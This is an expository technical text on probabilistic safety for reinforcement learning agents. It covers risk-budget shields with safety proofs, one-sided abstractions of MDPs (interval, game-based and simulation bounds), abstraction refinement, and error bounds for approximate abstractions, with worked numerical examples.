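An unsafe state has c = 1, so its budget must be 1. In the four-state example, an agent with budget 0.1 that takes B must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9b ≤ 0.1, where b is its budget if the next state is safe. The only solution is b = 0, so the agent can't take B again. If it takes A, it can keep the full 0.1.

The budget can also grow. In the warehouse, the long route leaves the robot in the aisle with probability 0.4 and leads to a fall with probability 0.03. Let p = 0.08, and let c be the exact risk value, which is 0.05 in the aisle, 0.1 on the ledge and 0 in the depot. The robot can't take the short route at once, because it leads to the ledge, which needs a budget of 0.1. If it takes the long route, it may propose any aisle budget b with 0.03 + 0.4b ≤ 0.08, so b can be as high as 0.125. If b is at least 0.1, a robot still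 in the aisle after one attempt can take the short route. The total risk of this plan is 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.07.

The robot can also randomise on the first step, taking the short route with probability 0.6 and the long route with probability 0.4. With an aisle budget of 0.05, the expected next budget is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × (0.03 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.08, which uses the whole budget. For fixed proposed budgets, the allowed mixtures of actions form a polytope whose corners each use at most two actions, so the 2025 implementation lets the learning algorithm pick a pair of actions and computes the mixture from the pair.

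The method also works in the other settings of the previous section. For a safety formula, the abstract state includes the memory state of the automaton. For a robust MDP, the shield checks the largest expected next budget that the adversary can cause. In every case, the agent may use any detail of the concrete state, such as the colour of the parcel, to choose among the allowed proposals.

### Why the certificate must be inductive

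If the certificate c is at most p in the initial state, the agent always has an allowed choice. Suppose the current budget y is at least c(ξ). The agent can pick an action that minimises the expected value of c at the next state and propose the values of c as the next budgets. Because c is inductive, the expected next budget is at most c(ξ), and so at most y. The next budget is again at least the value of c at the next state, so the same argument applies there.

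Plain value iteration doesn't provide such a function. Its values satisfy Bβₙ = βₙ₊₁ ≥ βₙ, which is the reverse of the required inequality. After three steps in the warehouse, it gives 0.042 for the aisle. If a designer used this number as the certificate, the shield would accept a limit of p = 0.042, although the least possible risk is 0.05. The robot would then have no allowed choice, because the long route needs an expected next budget of at least 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.042 = 0.0468 and the short route needs 0.1.

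Hamel-De le Court and colleagues name three algorithms that can compute a suitable upper bound: interval iteration, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration. None is clearly the fastest overall. Their experiments use interval iteration, which computes an increasing and a decreasing sequence of values until the two are close.

For the warehouse, the downward sequence starts at 0 for the depot, whose risk is known to be 0, and at 1 everywhere else. The aisle's value then falls to 0.43, 0.1, 0.07, 0.058 and 0.0532. The upward sequence reaches 0.0487 after the same five rounds, so the true value lies between 0.0487 and 0.0532. Every function in the downward sequence is inductive, because the first application of B raises no value and B preserves order. The designer can therefore stop at any point with a valid certificate. As the first section explained, end components need separate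 treatment, or the downward sequence may converge to values above the true ones.

Optimistic value iteration instead slightly raises the result of ordinary value iteration and tests whether the new function is inductive. For example, raising the aisle's four-step value from 0.0468 to 0.0568 gives a function that passes, because 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.0568 is about 0.0527, which is less than 0.0568.

### Proof that the shield is safe

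Theorem 1 of the 2026 paper states that every policy that obeys the shield has a risk of at most p in the concrete system. The proof tracks the budget along a run. Let Yₜ be the budget after t steps, so Y₀ = p, and let τ be the first time the run is unsafe, or ∞ if it never is.

Suppose the run so far ends in the concrete state s. The next budget depends only on the next cell. By exactness, the probability of each cell after action a is P̄(α(s), a, ξ′), whatever details of s the abstraction drops. The shield's check on the quotient model therefore also holds in the concrete system:

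E[Yₜ₊₁ | history up to t] ≤ Yₜ.

A sequence with this property is called a supermartingale. In a robust MDP, the inequality holds for every choice by the adversary because the shield checks the worst one.

Now freeze the budget once the run becomes unsafe, and let Zₙ be the frozen budget after n steps. Freezing can't make the expectation rise, so E[Zₙ] ≤ p. Zₙ is never negative, and it equals 1 if the run has become unsafe within n steps, because every unsafe state has budget 1. Therefore

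Pr(τ ≤ n) ≤ E[Zₙ] ≤ p for every n.

Letting n → ∞ gives a probability of at most p of ever reaching an unsafe state.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed proposals, so an untrained agent respects the limit p just as a trained one does. The 2025 theorem covers policies that depend only on the current state and budget, and the 2026 theorem also covers policies that use the whole history. Both assume that the model's probabilities are correct (or, for a robust MDP, that its sets contain the true ones). Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield can't prevent harm that its model doesn't capture.

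The 2025 experiments tested the method with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on six tasks with risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training. In PAC-MAN, the shield used an abstraction that left out the coins but still had more than 100,000 states. Two standard methods for learning under constraints, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, seemed to learn to respect the limit, but neither optimised the reward on every task.

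The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO. It was much slower on two grids where lava lay on the direct path to the goal. Unshielded PPO learned to walk straight ahead almost immediately, while the shielded agent had to find a detour.

### Safe policies that the shield excludes

The abstraction drops details that don't affect safety, but these may affect the reward. Suppose a robot arrives at a closed crate, which is full or empty with equal probability. It can look inside and then either reach in or leave. Reaching in breaks its arm with probability 0.4, whether or not the crate is full. The robot earns 1 for reaching into a full crate and nothing otherwise. The map that drops the crate's contents is exact, because the contents don't affect the probability of a broken arm. Let p = 0.2.

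The best safe policy reaches only into full crates. It has a risk of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and earns 0.5 on average. The shield reads only the cell "at the crate", so the robot has to propose the same budget whether the crate is full or empty, and this budget can be at most 0.2 on average. Reaching in with probability q needs a budget of 0.4q, so the robot can reach into a full crate with probability at most 0.5. It then earns only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the budget of 0.2 is unused when the crate is empty.

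To follow its preferred policy, the robot would have to propose a budget of 0.4 for a full crate and 0 for an empty one, which average to 0.2 when half the crates are full. The shield can't verify that average because the quotient model doesn't contain the proportion of full crates. The quotient model would be the same if nine crates in ten were full, but the policy would then have a risk of 0.36. If only one in ten were full, the risk would be 0.04, and the shield would still exclude the policy. A shield that relies on the quotient model alone can't distinguish the cases where the policy is safe from those where it isn't.

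This is consistent with the earlier result that every concrete policy has an abstract policy with the same risk. The abstract policy that matches the best safe concrete policy reaches into every crate with probability 0.5. Its risk is also 0.2, but it earns only 0.25.

According to the 2025 paper, its definitions adapt straightforwardly to a quotient model. That is enough for safety, but the crate example shows that optimality needs a further condition. In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues added the condition that the model be conditionally deterministic with respect to the abstraction, meaning that every abstract history that can occur corresponds to exactly one concrete history. The shield can then treat a budget for the next cell as a budget for a particular concrete state.

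PAC-MAN meets this condition if the coins always start in the same places, because the player's past positions determine which coins are left. The warehouse doesn't, because the robot may exchange its parcel at random and the abstract history doesn't record the colour.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In an ordinary MDP, if the reward depends only on the cell and the action, the matching abstract policy earns as much as the concrete one. When the condition fails and the dropped details affect the reward, the designer can put them back into the abstraction. With separate cells for full and empty crates, the shield allows the budgets 0.4 and 0, and the robot earns 0.5. The resulting model is larger and must include the probability that a crate is full.

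### The cost of an inexact certificate

Even when the abstraction is conditionally deterministic, a certificate that is too high can exclude safe policies. Let d be the largest difference between the certificate c and the true risk value of the quotient model, and let ξ₀ be the initial abstract state. Theorem 2 of the 2026 paper assumes that c(ξ₀) is below p. For every safe policy π, it then provides a policy that the shield allows and that behaves exactly like π with probability at least 1 − ε, where

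ε = d / (d + p − c(ξ₀)).

For d = 0.001, p = 0.05 and c(ξ₀) = 0.03, this gives ε = 0.001 / 0.021, or about 0.048.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the agent wants to follow π and proposes, for each next state, the risk that π still carries from there. These budgets satisfy the shield's check on the expected next budget. But they may lie below the certificate by up to d, so the agent adds d to each of them (up to a maximum of 1). The expected next budget on the first step may then be p + d, which is too much. The agent makes up for this by following π with probability 1 − ε and switching to a safest policy according to c with probability ε. The latter needs only c(ξ₀), so the average is

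(1 − ε)(p + d) + εc(ξ₀) = p,

and solving for ε gives the formula. In the example, (20/21) × 0.051 + (1/21) × 0.03 = 0.05. The agent randomises in this way only once. If it starts with π, the extra d carries over from each step to the next, and it can follow π forever.

If the total undiscounted reward of a run always lies between −B and B, the loss of reward is at most 2Bε. With a discount factor γ below 1 and rewards between −Z and Z at each step, the loss is at most 2Zε / (1 − γ). In the example, the loss is at most about 0.095 when B = 1. The bounds are for the worst case, in which the cautious policy earns the least possible reward whenever the agent switches to it.

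A small error can still cause a large loss if the limit is tight. With the same d = 0.001 but p − c(ξ₀) = 0.001, ε rises to 0.5. More computation reduces the error. In the warehouse, each further round of the downward iteration multiplies the aisle's error by 0.4, so five rounds reduce it about a hundredfold. With an exact certificate, the loss is zero. The 2025 paper had proved only that the loss approaches zero as the certificate approaches the true risk value, provided that some policy has a risk below p.

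### Shields without declared budgets

Such a shield can allow every safe policy, which may seem to conflict with an impossibility result in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a shield as a function that takes the history and the agent's proposed choice and returns the choice to execute. The history includes past choices, and the proposed choice may be random. A shield is safe if it turns every policy into one that respects the risk limit, and permissive if it leaves every safe policy unchanged. A shield can have both properties when the limit is 0, but for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, the paper gives a five-state MDP in which no shield has both.

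In their example for a limit of 0.5, the agent first goes left or right with probability 0.5 each. On either side, it can act cautiously, which is safe, or recklessly, which always leads to a bad state. A policy that is reckless on both sides has a risk of 1, so a safe shield must change the policy's choice on at least one side, say the left. A policy that is reckless only on the left has a risk of 0.5, so it is safe. But when it arrives on the left, its history and proposal are the same as those of the first policy, so the shield changes its choice too and therefore isn't permissive. The same argument works if the shield intervenes on the right.

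The missing information is what the agent would have done on the other side. In the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent supplies this in advance through its proposed budgets. An agent that plans to be reckless only on the left proposes 1 for the left and 0 for the right, with an average of 0.5. One that plans to be reckless on both sides would have to propose 1 for both, and the shield would reject this at the start. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of shield.

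The drawback of the budget method is that the agent has to declare suitable budgets. If the agent that is reckless only on the left proposes 0.5 for each side, it can act recklessly on the left only half the time, even though its intended policy is safe. A shield as Heck and colleagues define it doesn't need declared budgets, so it also works with an existing agent that outputs only actions.

Such a shield has to depend on an assumption about the branches it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield is based on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible there. It is permissive, but in the example it allows reckless actions on both sides, with a total risk of 1. Their pessimistic shield is based on the worst case in the other branches, which makes it safe but means that it forbids reckless actions on either side.

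Saturated shields lie between these two. They are safe, but allowing any further policy would make them unsafe. In the example, one such shield allows recklessness with probability up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right. Its designer has in effect fixed the budgets in advance, and a different split gives a different saturated shield.

Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield by going through recorded histories and choices one by one. They add a choice to the allowed set only if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The result depends on the order, since allowing an unimportant choice early can use up the risk limit and rule out a more important choice later.

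They tested this on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, where an unshielded, reward-seeking agent fell in with probability 0.125. With a limit of 0.1, their shield kept the risk at 0.1 and allowed about 20% of the agent's choices, compared with 2% for a shield that allows only the safest actions. With a limit of 0.2, the agent's risk was already below the limit, but the shield still blocked about 3% of its choices. A variant of the earlier shield by Jansen and colleagues, which compares each action with the safest one and keeps no record of past risk, did not keep the risk within the limit. In a power-management task with a limit of 0.01, it allowed every choice of an agent whose risk was 0.479.

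These constructions assume that the designer knows the complete MDP. Heck and colleagues expect them to extend to a safety-relevant quotient, but say the guarantees will need careful treatment.

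## Abstractions that bound the risk from one side

When the states in a cell have different probabilities of moving to other cells, no quotient model is correct for all of them. A one-sided abstraction can still support a guarantee, because its risk value is provably an upper or a lower bound on the true risk, and safety claims mostly need an upper bound.

Suppose a boat enters a harbour through the north or the south channel. Its probability of running aground depends on the wind.

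| Wind | north channel | south channel |
|---|---|---|
| east | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| west | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A boat either runs aground or docks safely. If it takes the better channel, it runs aground with probability 0.1 in an east wind and 0.3 in a west wind, so these are the risk values of the two states. An abstraction that leaves out the wind puts both states in one cell.

### Why averaging gives no bound

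A designer could give the cell the average of its members' probabilities. For an autopilot that always takes the better channel, the average is 0.2, which is too high for an east wind and too low for a west wind.

Averaging can fail even if both winds are equally likely at the start. For two trips, the averaged model gives a risk of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the wind stays the same for both trips, the probability that both are safe is 0.81 in an east wind and 0.49 in a west wind, so the overall risk is 0.35. If the wind always changes between trips, that probability is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the risk is 0.37. The averaged model is the same in both cases, so its value is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

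Averages can also be misleading when an agent is still choosing its actions. The average failure probability is 0.35 for the north channel and 0.4 for the south, so the safest policy in the averaged model always goes north. In a west wind, this policy fails with probability 0.6.

Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues prove in *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes* that smaller cells can increase the error. Their example uses rewards, but it also works for risk. Suppose there are 100 states. State 1 always leads to safety, states 2 to 10 each lead to the next state, and states 11 to 100 fail in the next step. The true risk is therefore 0 for state 1 and 1 for all the others. If all 100 states share a cell, the averaged risk r satisfies r = 0.9 + 0.09r, so r is about 0.989. Only state 1 has a large error, and the average error over all states is about 0.02. If states 11 to 100 are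 split off, the risk of the remaining cell satisfies r = 0.1 + 0.8r, so r = 0.5. All ten states in that cell then have an error of 0.5, and the average error over all 100 states rises to 0.05.

### Replacing the identity with inequalities

The proof for exact abstractions rests on the identity B(v∘α) = (B̄v)∘α. A bound needs only an inequality. Suppose two abstract operators B⁻ and B⁺ preserve order and satisfy, for every function v from abstract states to [0, 1],

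(B⁻v)∘α ≤ B(v∘α) ≤ (B⁺v)∘α.

Run value iteration with all three operators from the usual starting values, and call the abstract results β⁻ₙ and β⁺ₙ. If βₙ ≤ β⁺ₙ∘α for some n, then

βₙ₊₁ = Bβₙ ≤ B(β⁺ₙ∘α) ≤ (B⁺β⁺ₙ)∘α = β⁺ₙ₊₁∘α.

The lower bound follows in the same way. By induction, the true n-step risk of each state lies between the two abstract values of its cell, and letting n → ∞ extends this to an unbounded horizon.

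The constructions below differ in how they define B⁻ and B⁺. The row of s and a consists of the probabilities of moving from s to each cell under action a, and f(s, a) is the expected value of v under this row. At a safe state s, the true operator B gives the minimum of f(s, a) over the actions. The abstraction adds a choice of s within the cell, and the designer has to decide how to resolve it.

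### Extra choices

The simplest construction gives the abstract state every row of every member and treats selecting a row as an ordinary choice in an MDP. B⁺ takes the largest f(s, a) over all members and actions, and B⁻ takes the smallest. Both inequalities hold because the rows of s are among the choices. In the harbour, the choices fail with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, so the lower bound is 0.1 and the upper bound is 0.6.

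The upper bound of 0.6 is loose because the maximum covers the agent's own actions as well as the wind, so the bound must hold for even the riskiest policy. Fixing the policy removes this source of looseness. For the autopilot that takes the better channel, only two rows remain, with failure probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, so the maximum is 0.3.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applies this idea to neural network controllers. The network uses continuous measurements, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, to pick one of finitely many actions. The physical response is deterministic, but the actuator can malfunction. In the experiments, each action runs twice with probability 0.2. The aim is to bound the probability of failure within k steps for every starting state in a region, which may contain infinitely many states.

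Each abstract state is a box, with a range for every variable. The network may pick different actions in different parts of a box, so the method divides the box into parts with a single action each. To find these parts, it adds an output layer whose value is negative exactly where the network picks a given action, and computes bounds on that value over the box. If the upper bound is negative, the network picks the action everywhere in the box. If the lower bound is positive, it picks the action nowhere in the box. Otherwise, the method halves the box and repeats the check on each half, down to a chosen precision.

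Each part becomes one choice in the abstract MDP. For each way the actuator may behave, interval arithmetic gives a box that contains all the states the system can reach from that part, and the choice leads to this box with the probability of that behaviour. A box counts as failed if it contains any failure state.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that, for every concrete state s in a box ŝ,

Pr(failure within k steps from s) ≤ max Pr(failure within k steps from ŝ),

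where the maximum is over the policies of the abstract MDP. The controller is fixed, so these policies choose only among the parts of each box.

The proof is by induction on k. For k = 0, if s is a failure state, its box counts as failed. For larger k, one choice corresponds to the part containing s. Under this choice, the actuator's behaviour has the same probabilities in both models, and each concrete successor lies in the matching abstract box. By the induction hypothesis, that box has at least as high a failure probability over the remaining k − 1 steps as the successor. The maximum over all choices is at least as high as the value for this choice. The minimum over the choices would not be a valid lower bound, because a box counts as failed even if almost all of its states are safe.

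Bacci and Parker tested the method on a pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole. For some of the pendulum's starting regions, the upper bound was zero. But the analysis covered only seven time steps, while training episodes lasted up to 1,000. Even over seven steps, the pendulum model grew to about 160,000 abstract states, and the analysis took roughly 50 minutes.

### Simulation relations

The general condition behind this construction is a simulation relation. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) uses a definition in which a state q′ simulates a state q if both have the same labels and every choice in q has a counterpart in q′. The counterpart must be at least as likely as the original choice to lead into any set of states that contains every state simulating one of its members.

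With extra choices, each abstract state simulates every member of its cell, provided they share its labels. Each concrete choice is matched by its own row. The simulation condition holds because a set of concrete states can't have a higher probability than the cells that cover it.

Chadha and Viswanathan prove that safety properties carry over from the simulating model to the simulated one. If every policy of the abstract model has a risk of at most 0.3, so does every policy of the concrete model. The converse fails because a risky abstract policy may combine rows that no concrete run can combine. Their definition doesn't match actions by name, and a property must hold under all policies. Simulation therefore gives an upper bound on the greatest risk but can't show that a careful agent would do better.

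### Probability intervals

An interval MDP keeps the agent's actions separate. For each action and each pair of cells, it records the lowest and highest probability of moving from a member of the first cell into the second, and it allows any distribution within these intervals. For each action, B⁺ takes the largest expected value over the allowed distributions, and B⁻ takes the smallest. Both then take the minimum over actions, because the agent minimises. The inequalities hold because every member's true transition probabilities lie within the intervals.

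In the harbour, the probability of failure is between 0.1 and 0.6 for the north channel and between 0.3 and 0.5 for the south. The risk value is therefore between 0.1 and 0.5. The upper bound comes from the policy of always going south, which has a risk of at most 0.5 whatever the wind. The boat can follow this policy without knowing the wind.

Tagorti and colleagues prove the corresponding bounds for discounted rewards and credit them to Givan and colleagues, who called these models bounded-parameter MDPs. Intervals estimated from finite data have the same form but contain the true probabilities only with some level of confidence.

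Intervals can give loose bounds because they don't record which probabilities occur together. Suppose a cell has two states and one action. From the first state, the action fails with probability 0.1, leads to a reef with probability 0.3 and is otherwise safe. From the second, it fails with probability 0.3 and is otherwise safe. If the risk at the reef is 0.5, the true risks are 0.25 and 0.3. The intervals also permit a failure probability of 0.3 with a reef probability of 0.1, for a risk of 0.35, and a failure probability of 0.1 with a reef probability of 0.2, for a risk of 0.2. Neither state has either of these combinations. Using extra choices instead of intervals would give the tighter bounds of 0.25 and 0.3.

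For the same reason, splitting a cell can make interval bounds worse. In another example by Tagorti and colleagues, each of three states earns a reward of 1 per step and remains among the three with probability 0.7. When they share a cell, the interval for remaining is the single number 0.7, and the expected total reward is exactly 1/0.3, or about 3.33. After a split into {1, 2} and {3}, the model has a separate interval for moving to each part and no longer records that the two probabilities always add up to 0.7. The bounds remain correct, but they widen to between 2.89 and 3.89 for the first two states and between 3.02 and 3.72 for the third. The other two ways of splitting the cell in two also widen the bounds.

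In a model with extra choices, splitting a cell never loosens the bounds. Each new cell contains only some of the old members, and the rows of the finer model add up to those of the coarser one. The inequalities between the concrete and abstract operators therefore also hold between the operators of the finer and coarser models.

### A game between the agent and the abstraction

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2006), in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, assign the two sources of choice to separate players in a stochastic game. In each round, an adversary picks a member of the current cell, the agent picks an action enabled in that member, and chance determines the next cell. For the upper bound, the adversary maximises the risk while the agent minimises it, so B⁺ takes the maximum over s of the minimum over a of f(s, a). For the lower bound, both players minimise the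 risk.

The adversary could have picked the concrete state s itself, so the true value at s, which is the minimum over a of f(s, a), lies between the minimum and maximum over all members of the cell. In the harbour, the adversary can choose between a risk of 0.1 in an east wind and 0.3 in a west wind. These are the tightest possible bounds for this cell because each is the true risk of one of its members.

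The game can also bound the greatest risk if the agent maximises the risk instead. The greatest risk is 0.5 in an east wind and 0.6 in a west wind, and the game again gives exactly these bounds.

| Abstraction of the harbour cell | bounds on the least risk | bounds on the greatest risk |
|---|---|---|
| extra choices | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| intervals | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| game | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

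The game's upper bound of 0.3 holds only for an agent that can see the wind, because in the game the agent moves after the adversary has picked a state. A policy that reads only the abstract state can't achieve it. If the boat always goes north, it may fail with probability 0.6, and if it always goes south, with probability 0.5. Randomising helps somewhat, since going north with probability 2/7 gives a risk of about 0.386 in either wind. A designer who wants to run the abstract policy without the dropped details therefore shouldn't rely on the game's bound.

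The bounds from all three constructions can be loose over several steps, because the constructions allow a different member of the cell at every visit. For two trips with the better channel each time, the game bounds the risk between 0.19 and 0.51. If the wind always changes between trips, the true risk is 0.37. The averaged model's 0.36 is closer, but that model gives no bound on its error.

### Finding and splitting a coarse cell

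If the upper bound is above the acceptable limit, the system may be unsafe or the abstraction may be too coarse. Counterexample-guided refinement tests which is true. It starts with a few large cells and computes the greatest risk in the abstract model. If this is within the limit, the system is safe. Otherwise, the procedure extracts a counterexample, a part of the abstract model whose risk alone exceeds the limit, and checks whether the concrete system can behave the same way. If it can, the system is unsafe. If it can't, the procedure splits a cell to remove the false counterexample and repeats the analysis.

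For example, suppose the boat starts in the open sea and always arrives outside the harbour in an east wind. The autopilot takes the better channel, and the risk limit is 0.2. The abstract model with extra choices has a risk of 0.3, which exceeds the limit. Its counterexample goes from the sea to the harbour cell, takes the row that fails with probability 0.3, and runs aground. In the concrete system, that row applies only in a west wind, so the boat can't follow the counterexample past the harbour cell, and this is the cell to split. Splitting it into separate cells for the two winds lowers the bound to 0.1, which is within the limit, and the analysis ends. If the boat always arrived in a west wind, the same counterexample would be real.

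In a model without probabilities, one bad run is often enough as a counterexample. Chadha and Viswanathan explain why a collection of runs works poorly for MDPs. The earlier machine, which fails with probability 0.01 at each step, has a risk of 1 over an unlimited future. Refuting the claim that its risk is at most 0.99 takes 459 runs, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is the first power of 0.99 below 0.01. No finite list of runs refutes the claim that the risk is below 1. A single loop that fails with probability 0.01 and otherwise repeats refutes both claims.

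Chadha and Viswanathan therefore use as a counterexample a small MDP and a simulation relation that links it to the abstract model. The counterexample is valid if the concrete system also simulates the small MDP, through a relation consistent with this link. Finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete, but a simple polynomial-time algorithm finds one from which no state or transition can be removed without losing the violation.

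The bounds can also guide refinement. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) builds a refinement loop on the game. A wide gap between a cell's lower and upper bounds indicates that the abstraction is too coarse, and the loop can stop once the gap is small enough. The model checker PRISM uses these techniques to verify probabilistic timed automata, which combine random choices with clocks. Bacci and Parker use a simpler rule, splitting the starting regions whose upper bound exceeds the limit and rebuilding the part of the model reachable from them. After 50 such steps, the pendulum model had about 225,000 states, and the method had found more safe regions.

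Most refinement methods build the whole abstract model before they decide where to split. Szekeres, Marussy and Majzik (2024), in *A Lazy Abstraction Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, refine the model while exploring it. Each node contains one concrete state and a label for the set of states it represents. The label initially covers all states. If an action is enabled in some of the states the label covers but not all, the algorithm shrinks the label. Labels in unexplored parts of the system therefore stay coarse. The algorithm requires the same actions to be enabled throughout a label because a direct transfer of the earlier algorithm for systems without probabilities would give an upper bound on the risk, but with no control over how loose it is.

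### Whether finer cells lead to the true probability

Repeatedly splitting the cells of a finite model eventually produces single states and makes the bounds exact, but every cell of a continuous system still contains infinitely many states, so it isn't obvious that the bounds converge. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) study convergence for robust MDPs, which they call uncertain MDPs, in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*. The agent maximises the probability of satisfying a temporal specification within T steps while staying safe. The abstract model gives a lower and an upper bound on that probability.

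The central condition is vanishing ambiguity. For each cell and action, the abstract model has a set of possible distributions. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Ambiguity vanishes if the largest Wasserstein distance between two distributions in the same set goes to zero as the cells shrink. Theorem 1 states that both bounds, and the success probability of the computed controller, then converge to the best achievable probability, uniformly over starting states.

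The theorem assumes known dynamics, finitely many actions and a bounded safe region. A small change in the state or the disturbance must cause only a proportionally small change in the next state, and the next state must have a bounded probability density. These assumptions make the true value functions continuous, even though the specification has sharp boundaries, so moving probability a short distance changes the expected value very little. The total error is at most the sum of T one-step errors, each of which goes to zero.

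Gracia and Lahijanian then compare two ways of building the abstract model. Both divide the possible disturbances into small pieces and compute the set of states the system can reach from each cell under each action and piece. In a set-valued MDP, each piece's probability goes to the cells that its reachable set touches, and the adversary decides how to divide it among them. As the cells and pieces shrink, the reachable sets shrink too and the ambiguity vanishes, so the bounds converge.

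The interval construction computes a lower and an upper probability separately for each destination cell. The lower probability is the total probability of the pieces whose reachable set lies entirely inside the cell, and the upper probability is the total for those whose reachable set touches it. Theorem 4 shows that these bounds need not converge if the dynamics can stretch a region.

Their proof does not specify the exact dynamics, but the following system illustrates how it works. A position x on a line moves in one step to 2x + w, where the disturbance w is uniformly distributed over the two intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. The goal is to be at a positive position after one step. From any x between 0 and 0.1, the true probability of reaching the goal is 0.5.

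Suppose the abstraction divides the line into cells of width 0.1 and the disturbances into twenty pieces of width 0.1, each with probability 0.05. Within the cell from 0 to 0.1, the term 2x varies by 0.2, and w varies by 0.1 within a piece. Each reachable set therefore has length 0.3 and touches three cells. None fits inside a single cell, so every lower probability is 0. Each of the ten positive pieces adds 0.05 to the upper probabilities of three goal cells, so these upper probabilities sum to 10 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.5. Because the sum is at least 1, the adversary can place all the probability on the goal. By the same count for the ten negative pieces, it can also place all the probability outside the goal, so the bounds are 0 and 1.

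Making everything ten times finer gives 100 positive pieces, each with probability 0.005 and each still touching three cells. The upper probabilities again sum to 1.5, and the bounds are still 0 and 1. In the set-valued model, the probability of each positive piece must stay within its own three cells, all of which lie in the goal, so the goal receives exactly 0.5 at either resolution.

Not every interval abstraction fails. In the same system, one could compute the exact range of probabilities for moving from any x in the starting cell to each destination cell. For most destinations the range is a single number, and the bounds tighten from 0.4 and 0.6 at width 0.1 to 0.49 and 0.51 at width 0.01. Gracia and Lahijanian likewise limit their result to the construction they study. They note that earlier methods with the tightest possible intervals do converge, under restrictive assumptions such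 as linear dynamics or additive Gaussian disturbances. Vanishing ambiguity is sufficient for convergence, and they leave open whether it is necessary.

Treating the whole goal as a single cell avoids the problem in the one-step example, because each positive piece then leads entirely into that cell. But Gracia and Lahijanian argue that the problem returns over longer horizons, because the states from which the system can reach the goal still occupy many cells.

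In one experiment, a controller had to bring a temperature between 20.75 and 21.25 degrees within 20 steps while keeping it between 19 and 22. After eight rounds of refinement, with 1,280 cells, the set-valued bounds were within 2 percentage points of each other, while the interval bounds had not improved. In another experiment, with a cart moving in two dimensions, the interval bounds stayed close to 0 and 1 over a large part of the state space.

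## Approximate abstractions over a finite horizon

An approximate safety abstraction, like a quotient model, has a single probability for each transition between cells, but these probabilities may be slightly wrong. It suits systems whose states are nearly alike, and its error in the risk has a known bound that grows with the number of steps.

Let α map S onto Ξ so that states in the same cell have the same labels and the same enabled actions. The row of a state s under an action a again consists of the probabilities of moving from s to each cell. The abstract model has a row P̂(ξ, a, ·) for every abstract state ξ and action a. It is an approximate safety abstraction with one-step error η if, for every safe state s and every action a, the total variation distance between the row of s under a and P̂(α(s), a, ·) is at most η. The condition leaves out unsafe states because their risk is 1 in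 both models. If η is 0, the abstraction is exact for the risk.

For example, suppose the robot on the ledge now falls with probability 0.12 from the right and still 0.10 from the left, and an engineer's model uses 0.115 for both. The rows for the right and left states are at distances 0.005 and 0.015 from the abstract row, so η = 0.015.

### Two sources of one-step error

Choose a reference row for each cell and action, such as the true row of one member. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the row of s to the abstract row is at most

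(distance from the row of s to the reference row) + (distance from the reference row to the abstract row).

The first term is large if the cell contains dissimilar states, and the second is large if the abstract probabilities are wrong. On the ledge, with a reference row that gives a 0.11 probability of falling, the terms are at most 0.01 and 0.005.

More data can reduce only the second term. Changing the partition can reduce the first, but smaller cells do not always help, because the rows then record finer distinctions. In the warehouse, the map that drops the parcel's colour is exact. If the designer separates only the depot states by colour, the two aisle states still share a cell, but their rows for the long route are now 0.33 apart.

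The reference row is usually that of a concrete state. Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, instead construct "virtual" states whose rows need not belong to any member of the cell. The resulting error is never larger than with the best concrete representative. For two states, using the midpoint halves the error. With three states, halving it may be impossible. For example, if each state sends 0.03 of its probability to a different cell and they otherwise agree, their rows are 0.03 apart, and the best common row is 0.02 from each. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, show that a linear program can find such a central row in polynomial time.

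The error must bound differences in the probability of moving to any set of cells, as well as to any single cell. Zacchia Lun and colleagues start from the maximum difference over all unions of cells but then equate it with the largest difference for a single cell, which can be much smaller. Suppose one state moves to each of five cells with probability 0.15 and to each of five others with probability 0.05, and a second state has these probabilities swapped. The two states' probabilities differ by 0.1 for each cell, but the total variation distance is 0.5. If the first five cells always lead to failure in the next step and the others to safety, the two states' risks of failure within two steps are 0.75 and 0.25.

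### The error after T steps

Let βₙ be the true n-step risk and β̂ₙ the abstract one. The claim is that

|βₙ(s) − β̂ₙ(α(s))| ≤ nη for every state s and every n.

For n = 0, both risks are 1 on unsafe states and 0 on safe ones. Suppose the claim holds for n, and consider a safe state s and an action a. The true (n + 1)-step risk of taking a is the average of βₙ over the next concrete state. Replacing βₙ by β̂ₙ∘α changes this average by at most nη and gives an average of β̂ₙ over the true row. Replacing the true row by the abstract row changes the average by at most η, because β̂ₙ lies between 0 and 1. The risk of each action therefore differs by at most (n + 1)η between the models, and so does the smallest of these risks.

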